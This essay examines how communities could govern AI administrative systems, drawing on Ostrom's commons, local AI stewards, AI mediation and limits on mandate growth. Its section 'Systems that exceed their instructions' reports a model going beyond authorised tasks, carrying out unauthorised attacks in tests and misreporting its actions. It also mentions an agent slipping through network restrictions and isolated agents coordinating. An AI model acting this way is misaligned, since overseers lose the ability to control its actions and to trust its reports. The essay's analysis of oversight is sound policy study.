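Bargaining treats each spillover as something to price. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had instead managed shared resources by making rules together. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that a shared pasture is doomed, since each herder keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage. Many people concluded that only private ownership or government control could save such resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains Ostrom's 1990 reply that Hardin had described a pasture open to anyone, whereas real communities often limit who may use a resource and how. She documented fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that had lasted this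 way, some for centuries.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. An AI could calculate a better limit each year from the weather and the state of the grass. But the villagers could check that a neighbour was following their rule by looking in the neighbour's barn, and they could all see that it applied to everyone.

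Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. The table applies them to farmers who draw water from the valley's river in a dry summer.

| Design principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list names the farms that may draw water and the stretch of river they may use |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Farms that take more water do more work on the channels |
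| Users help to change the rules | The farmers vote on the rota each spring |
| Monitors answer to the users | The farmers appoint a warden to read the meters |
| Penalties that grow | A first offence brings a warning, and a fifth costs a farm its turn |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel of neighbours hears complaints within a week |
| Outside recognition | The national government accepts the farmers' right to make these rules |
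| Nested layers | Each village runs its own rota, and a valley committee divides the water among villages |

AI could do much of this work, such as reading every meter, forecasting the flow and drafting next spring's rota, while the farmers kept the power to change the rules and dismiss the warden. It would be less useful for deciding whether to warn or fine a farmer with a sick child, because the other farmers may be less willing to cooperate if they haven't made that judgement themselves.

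Ostrom identified the eight features by studying arrangements that had already lasted or failed, so her findings don't show that any community that copies them will succeed. The findings are most encouraging for groups with a settled membership and a shared interest in the resource. The flood barrier is a harder case, because the river town can harm the lower town without harming itself. The last two features also depend on larger bodies, so Ostrom's work supports many overlapping centres of decision, known as a polycentric order, more than it supports communities that govern themselves alone.

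### Local AI stewards

In *Civic AI*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, propose a similar arrangement for AI, made up of many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. They call each system a *kami*, after the spirits that Shinto associates with a particular river, forest or tree. The project's home page describes a *kami* as "a bounded local steward, not a universal governor", so one responsible for a river would not also manage the forest.

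Software can easily spread, so engineering and politics have to keep each steward bounded. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang lists caps on resources, expiry dates, agreements not to expand, and a fresh democratic decision before a steward takes on anything new. Stewards would deal with one another under shared rules, as countries do under treaties. Following the principle of subsidiarity, a national system would step in only when a city's system could not solve a problem.

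The proposal draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's work on care. The University of Oxford's *Civic AI* page sets out six principles based on that work, including noticing needs, taking responsibility for them and responding to feedback from the people who receive help. Krier's agents ask what each person would pay, whereas a steward is supposed to notice that the night worker is exhausted even if she has no money to offer.

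Citizens deliberate more slowly than software acts, so Civic AI suggests two lanes in its answers to common objections. Citizens take their time setting limits, including when a steward must stop, and the steward can then act quickly within those limits. In the river town, residents might spend a winter deciding when the system may close a road, and the system could then close one within seconds during a flood.

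According to the same answers, the proposal does not yet establish who decides what counts as local, or who may pass a problem upwards. This is a serious gap because whoever draws the boundary may in effect make the decision. For example, a steward for the river town and a steward for the whole river would both count as local but could disagree about the flood barrier.

### AI as a mediator

A mediator needs no authority over the outcome. Taiwan has used software called Polis since 2015, when it faced a conflict over the ride-hailing company Uber. People submit short statements and vote on each other's, but they cannot reply. The software groups people by how they vote and highlights statements that appeal to more than one group. Users who want attention therefore have a reason to write something their opponents could accept.

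Taiwan later applied a similar method to fake investment advertisements that used the faces of famous people. According to Tang (2026), the government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to take part, then brought together 447 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, in 44 online groups of about ten. AI helped run the discussions, transcribed them and combined the proposals. Participants suggested requiring digital signatures on advertisements and making platforms liable for the money people lost. Tang reports that 85 per cent endorsed the main package, the rest said they could live with it, and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year.

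These are Tang's own figures, and they do not show how much the AI contributed, because nobody ran the same assembly without it. The fall also depended on a law that the legislature passed and the state could enforce. Taiwan's solution also had a spillover, as the river town's barrier did. Civic AI cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta, the owner of Facebook, had rerouted such advertisements to nearby countries without the same rules.

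The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, has better experimental evidence behind it. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. One AI model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the drafts likely to win the widest support, then revised the winner in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

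Mediation can sometimes succeed where bargaining fails, because Myerson and Satterthwaite take people's values as fixed, while mediation can change those values or produce new options. The night worker may care less about an hour of drumming after an apology, and the mediator may think of the soundproofed room. People would still have an incentive to bluff about who should pay for the room. The mediator decides nothing, but it has some power because it chooses which statements people see. The town could limit this power by letting residents read every contribution and write their own draft.

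### When many systems act like one

All these designs lose much of their value if the separate systems are not independent. Suppose each of 25 towns has a flood-warning system with a 1 in 25 chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, about one town a year loses its warnings, and its neighbours can pass theirs on. If every system has the same flaw, the average number of failures is the same, but all 25 systems fail together about once in 25 years, and no town has warnings to pass on.

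Buying AI systems from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The same year, Amine Allouah and colleagues found that AI shopping agents often concentrated on a few products and ignored others entirely. A new version of a model could also abruptly change which products it favoured, so a café in the valley could lose half its customers overnight after an update.

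A shared adviser can also weaken competition. In 2024 the American government sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, claiming that the company used their private data to help them keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing and agreed to a settlement in 2025. Separate systems may also work together without anyone's permission. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and coordinated their actions.

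Who owns the agents matters as much as the model. In Krier's scheme, an agent serves its user only within the law and its provider's terms. He expects competition to keep providers loyal to users, since people can switch. But an agent that has spent ten years learning someone's preferences is hard to replace unless the user can transfer what it has learned to a new one. If two companies supplied nearly all the agents, their terms would govern most of the valley's bargaining without either company holding public office.

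A community can own some parts of an AI system more easily than others. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes data, computing power, models, knowledge about how well they work, and energy. DemocracyNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens* describes a local AI that runs on a small specialised computer or a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, and calls the hardware "a significant investment", though a town could afford it. Running a model on such a machine would protect the town from a supplier withdrawing or changing it without permission. The town would still depend on someone else to train the model, so it would inherit any flaws the model had.

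### What still needs a common authority

A deal is worth little if one side can ignore it. If the delivery company's agent agrees to pay $3.90 and the company refuses to pay, the households need a court. Software could hold the money in advance for a deal that small, but it cannot make the river town open a flood gate. Courts can enforce a large number of contracts without deciding their terms. Krier accepts that deals need enforcement, and wants the state to guarantee the framework for bargaining instead of planning the results.

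The rights that people bargain over need a common source too. If the drummer's agent relies on one list of rights and the night worker's agent relies on another, each will expect the other to pay. Somebody also has to decide what is not for sale. Krier gives the example of a method that would let one person release a devastating pathogen. Nobody could ask every potential victim for a price, and the attacker might not want money, so Krier leaves such cases to the state.

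Finally, some people have no agent, or none that can speak for them reliably. A public programme could give agents to residents who cannot afford them, and a walk-in office could serve those who don't want one. That would not help a baby, or the people who will live below the barrier in 60 years, because neither can instruct an agent. The daughter's father is a harder case. An agent he had used for years might have records showing that he never wanted to leave his house, while he now says on some days that he would like the company. His daughter's agent cannot decide for him because it represents her. If the family disagrees, a court, or a guardian accountable to a court, has to decide who speaks for him.

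## Who sets the limits of the system's mandate, and can they hold?

A town that gives an AI administrative system a limited mandate also has to keep it limited. The mandate can gradually widen without anyone having bad intentions, starting when the system does its first job well and people give it another. But the limits also have to hold if the system turns out not to be competent or well-meaning.

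### Three ways a mandate grows

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes three ways a mandate can grow, one of which is through ordinary votes. The river town's council might hand over the bus timetable, see waiting times fall, and then add parking, road repairs and school hours. Each vote may be sensible. But if the council hands over a tenth of its remaining decisions every year, after ten years it will make only about 35 of every 100 decisions it used to make, without ever having voted on a change that large.

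A mandate can also grow in a crisis. Suppose the river is rising and the system orders an evacuation without the authority to do so. If everyone survives, few residents will want to punish anyone for it, and the public will probably expect the system to do the same next time.

A mandate can also expand because its boundaries are unclear. Even a seemingly narrow task, such as running the buses, depends on roadworks, parking and school opening times. A system that finds such connections can make an honest case for controlling each of these too, and a more capable system will find more connections.

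Rost suggests constitutional rules that are hard to change to slow the mandate's growth through votes, emergency procedures written in advance to limit its growth in a crisis, and an independent body to rule on unclear boundaries.

### Six tests for a limited authority

These remedies are part of a larger study of whether people could govern a system far more capable than they are. Rost imagines a system with authority over a single domain, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Lower levels of government keep full authority over everything else. People can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and its mandate ends unless they renew it. He also assumes the system at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests and treats each as a necessary condition.

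| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the system's authority be justified to citizens? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see its reasons, make it answer for them and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
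| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and direct it? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower bodies cannot, and stay there? | Fails, but better design might repair this |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if the system breaks down? | Fails, but better design might repair this |

A society could improve resilience by having several systems check one another instead of relying on one. It could keep the mandate from spreading by writing boundaries that independent reviewers can enforce. Rost thinks the failures in legitimacy and non-domination are deeper, because citizens cannot assess or contest reasoning that no human could follow. He distinguishes this from ordinary secrecy. For example, American courts have used a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. Its developer kept the method secret, but people could have understood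 it if they had seen it.

Probably little of a town's business would be beyond human understanding, because an answer that is hard to find can be easy to check. No surgeon could search every combination of kidney swaps, but a hospital can confirm that each proposed pair is compatible and count the transplants. The problem is more serious when a decision is based entirely on a forecast that only the system can make, such as a flood plan for the next 80 years.

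Another objection is that the tests come from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results. For example, central banks largely pass the accountability test, while emergency powers do badly on corrigibility. The tests can therefore distinguish between human institutions, but someone who judges governments only by results could still reject these tests.

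### Do separate checks fail together?

A central bank that explains its decisions badly may still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. Rost argues that separate checks like these would fail together if the system were far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on the overseers being able to judge its work.

Suppose an auditor, a council committee and a court each miss one in ten improper extensions of the mandate. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one in 1,000 will get past all three. But if they all rely on the system's own reports and are misled by the same ones, one in ten will get past all three.

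Rost's claim is partly true by definition, since he calls a gap in ability radical only once it stops overseers from judging well enough for such checks to work. But some checks need little judgement, so overseers can keep checking whether a system stays within its mandate long after they can no longer check the quality of its decisions. They need great skill to work out whether a timetable is the best possible, but almost none to notice that a system authorised to run buses has changed a school's opening time or that its mandate ran out in June.

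The limits can still fail if the system keeps the only records of what it did, or if officials sign whatever it drafts. The council could use a second AI to inspect the first, but a second AI helps less if it makes the same mistakes, as models from different companies often do.

### The European Union's yellow card

The European Union has a procedure for stopping a higher body from taking on too much. When the European Commission proposes a law outside the Union's exclusive powers, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that it breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two. EU Monitor's *Yellow card (subsidiary control mechanism)* explains that objections carrying a third of the votes, or a quarter in matters such as policing, oblige the Commission to review the proposal. The Commission can then withdraw, change or keep it, but must give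 reasons. Objections carrying half the votes trigger an "orange card", which makes it easier for the Union's legislators to reject the proposal.

National parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, over a proposal known as Monti II. Trade unions feared that court rulings had put companies' freedom to do business across borders above the right to strike, and the Commission wanted a law stating that neither came first. According to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2012 on Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2013), twelve chambers objected, casting 19 votes when 18 were needed. The Commission withdrew the proposal.

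This is only weak evidence that the procedure works. The Commission decided that its proposal had not breached subsidiarity, and withdrew it because it was unlikely to win enough support from governments and the European Parliament. The treaty article behind the proposal required every government to agree, so any one of them could have blocked it without a yellow card. Many of the objections also concerned the proposal's legal basis or usefulness rather than whether countries could handle the matter themselves.

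Cooper (2015), in *A yellow card for the striker*, takes a more favourable view. He shows that Denmark's parliament had organised the others, so the result was no coincidence, and concludes that parliaments can influence the Union together. Höpner (2016) studied the same case and thinks the hopes it raised "go much too far". Cooper's evidence shows that parliaments can coordinate, but not that the Commission would have given way if governments had supported the law.

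The record since then supports Höpner. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts three yellow cards and no orange ones since 2009. After the second yellow card, over a European public prosecutor, 20 countries went ahead without the others. The third, over workers posted abroad, had no effect. Two cases from the procedure reached the Union's top court, which found no breach in either. The resolution finds little sign that the Commission changes its proposals much in response to objections.

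National parliaments also object less often. They sent 70 formal subsidiarity objections in 2012 but only 14 in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), although 2024 was a quieter year because a new Commission was taking office. They are still interested in European laws, and The Brussels Times' *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025* reports 453 opinions of all kinds in 2025. The Commission now gives a joint reply when objections reach seven votes, but its response to the European Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026), states that formal changes to the procedure would require a new treaty.

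Suppose 30 towns had a similar right to object to an AI administrative system's proposals. AI could help them read every proposal in time, which has been difficult for national parliaments. But a proposal that harmed only the river town would get only one of the ten objections needed. The towns would also have no reason to object if they themselves wanted to hand over more work. *The game of cards* similarly concludes that checking subsidiarity does not deal satisfactorily with "competence creep", the European name for mandate growth.

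A procedure for checking proposals also does little in a crisis. Article 122 of one of the Union's treaties allows emergency measures without the European Parliament's usual role in lawmaking. The Parliament objected when the Commission used it as the legal basis for an €800 billion defence plan. The Commission replied that recent crises had required exceptional responses and that the article had let the Union act quickly. Both may be right, since emergency powers are useful in a crisis but institutions are also tempted to use them at other times.

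### Comparing the limits a town could set

A town could list the system's powers and leave everything else to people. The list works better if it names specific actions, such as "set bus times", instead of broad subjects like "transport", because a capable system could argue that almost anything falls under a broad subject. The American Constitution, for example, lists the powers of Congress, including the power to regulate trade between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this power covered a farmer, Roscoe Filburn, who had grown extra wheat to use on his own farm. The Court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would buy less wheat and affect its price across the country.

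Expiry dates are easier to enforce. Rost describes the dictators of the Roman Republic, who received sweeping powers in an emergency but for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The limit depended on other Romans being able to enforce it, and it failed when Julius Caesar, backed by an army, became dictator for life. Modern powers with expiry dates are often renewed. In 2001 the American Congress put time limits on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Renewal is even more likely if nobody else can still do the work.

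Subsidiarity already puts the burden of proof on the centre. A very capable system could often meet that burden, but less easily if it had to outperform a council that was itself using the system's help.

A right to opt out lets a town refuse what others accept. Denmark won exemptions from several European policies in the 1990s. Its voters rejected the euro in 2000 but gave up the exemption from defence policy in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The exemptions let them decide each matter when they were ready. Opting out works badly when one town's choices strongly affect others. If the river town could opt out of the limit on how much water it sends downstream, the lower town would have no protection.

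An independent court can settle boundary disputes if neither the system nor its supplier chooses the judges or provides the only expert evidence. The court must also be willing to rule against the centre. From 1937 until 1995, the US Supreme Court struck down no federal law for exceeding Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. A court may also act too late to undo an emergency measure, although it can still stop that measure from becoming a precedent.

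All these limits are worth less if people can no longer do the system's work themselves. When Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, it had very few experienced trade negotiators, because the Union had negotiated for it since 1973. It had to recruit quickly, and hired a New Zealander to lead the effort. The river town could keep its skills by having the council run the buses without the system for two weeks a year. Passengers would lose only about 4 per cent of the time the system saves them, and the council would find out whether it could still run the buses itself.

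| Limit | Growth it restrains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Listed powers | Through unclear boundaries | Almost everything affects everything else |
| Expiry dates | In a crisis, and by votes nobody revisits | Renewal becomes routine |
| Burden of proof on the centre | By votes | A very capable system can often meet it |
| Right to opt out | By other towns' votes | It fails where spillovers are large |
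| Independent court | Through unclear boundaries | Judges may be slow or defer to the centre |
| Keeping people able to do the work | None directly, but it makes all growth reversible | It costs money and practice |

The system shouldn't write or change these limits, because it could then authorise itself. Nor should its supplier, which may earn more from a broader mandate. The council is a better choice, but it finds handing over work convenient. One answer is to make adding a power harder than removing one. The town might require two votes, six months apart and each with a two-thirds majority, to give the system a new subject, but only one ordinary vote to take a subject back. A third of the council could then block a useful handover, such as control of the flood alarm. Most rules that are hard to change bind later majorities, but this one would still let them take a subject back.

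### Systems that exceed their instructions

Legal limits work only if the system obeys them, and current systems do not always obey. In September 2026 Reuters and other outlets, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of its actions, which would mislead any overseer who relied on its reports.

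The British government's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests, the model carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. In some runs GPT-6 Astra continued even after being told that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

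These figures show that a written list of powers is not enough by itself, and that more capable models do not necessarily keep to their limits better. They do not show how often a model would exceed a mandate to run buses. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

Limits are hard to maintain partly because persistence is useful. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to balance this against staying within scope. A town would face the same trade-off. It would want a system that finds another route when a bridge closes but doesn't open a private road without asking.

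The town can reduce the risk by withholding access as well as permission. A system that writes timetables does not need the controls for the flood gates. Such barriers can fail, however. OpenAI paused some work on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. The town would also need records that the system cannot alter and a way to switch it off without its cooperation.

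OpenAI's decision shows that a limit can hold when someone tests for violations and is willing to lose a product over them. But OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the internal tests and made the decision. A town that depended on such a company would want someone outside the company to have the power to stop the system too.

### When people are no longer needed

A town could write good limits and still lose the power to enforce them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions can neglect people's wishes with fewer consequences for themselves, even if no AI tries to seize power.

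Suppose residents pay 80 per cent of the river town's taxes. If a tenth of them leave in protest at the council's decisions, the town loses about 8 per cent of its revenue. If automated businesses later pay 90 per cent of the taxes, the same protest costs the town about 1 per cent. Residents can still vote, but they have lost one means of making the council listen.

One reply is that people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This is a good reply as long as elections decide who governs, but elections depend on officials who count the votes honestly and soldiers who refuse to overturn the result. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader might need the cooperation of far fewer people.

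Another reply is that AI could give people more influence, because everyone could have an assistant that reads council papers and argues their case. That would help if the assistants served their users' interests and the council still had to respond. Kulveit and colleagues worry that losing influence in one area makes it harder to correct losses in others. For example, people who have lost their wages may turn to the state for help just as the state comes to depend on them less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also argue that economic centralisation tends to bring political centralisation.

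Oil states are a rough comparison. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway stayed democratic, but it had strong institutions before it found large oil fields in 1969. This suggests that a society should set limits on an AI administrative system while the government still needs its people, although one country is not much evidence.

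AI developers have published principles about concentrated power. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Its stated reason is that people seizing power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove this check by doing the work of those others.

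Refusals of this kind could make a coup harder, if the models follow the principles and the companies don't abandon them. The refusals would do much less to limit the ordinary growth of the system's mandate. A council that lawfully hands the system one more subject each year is not seizing power, so a model that follows these principles could reasonably help draft every handover.
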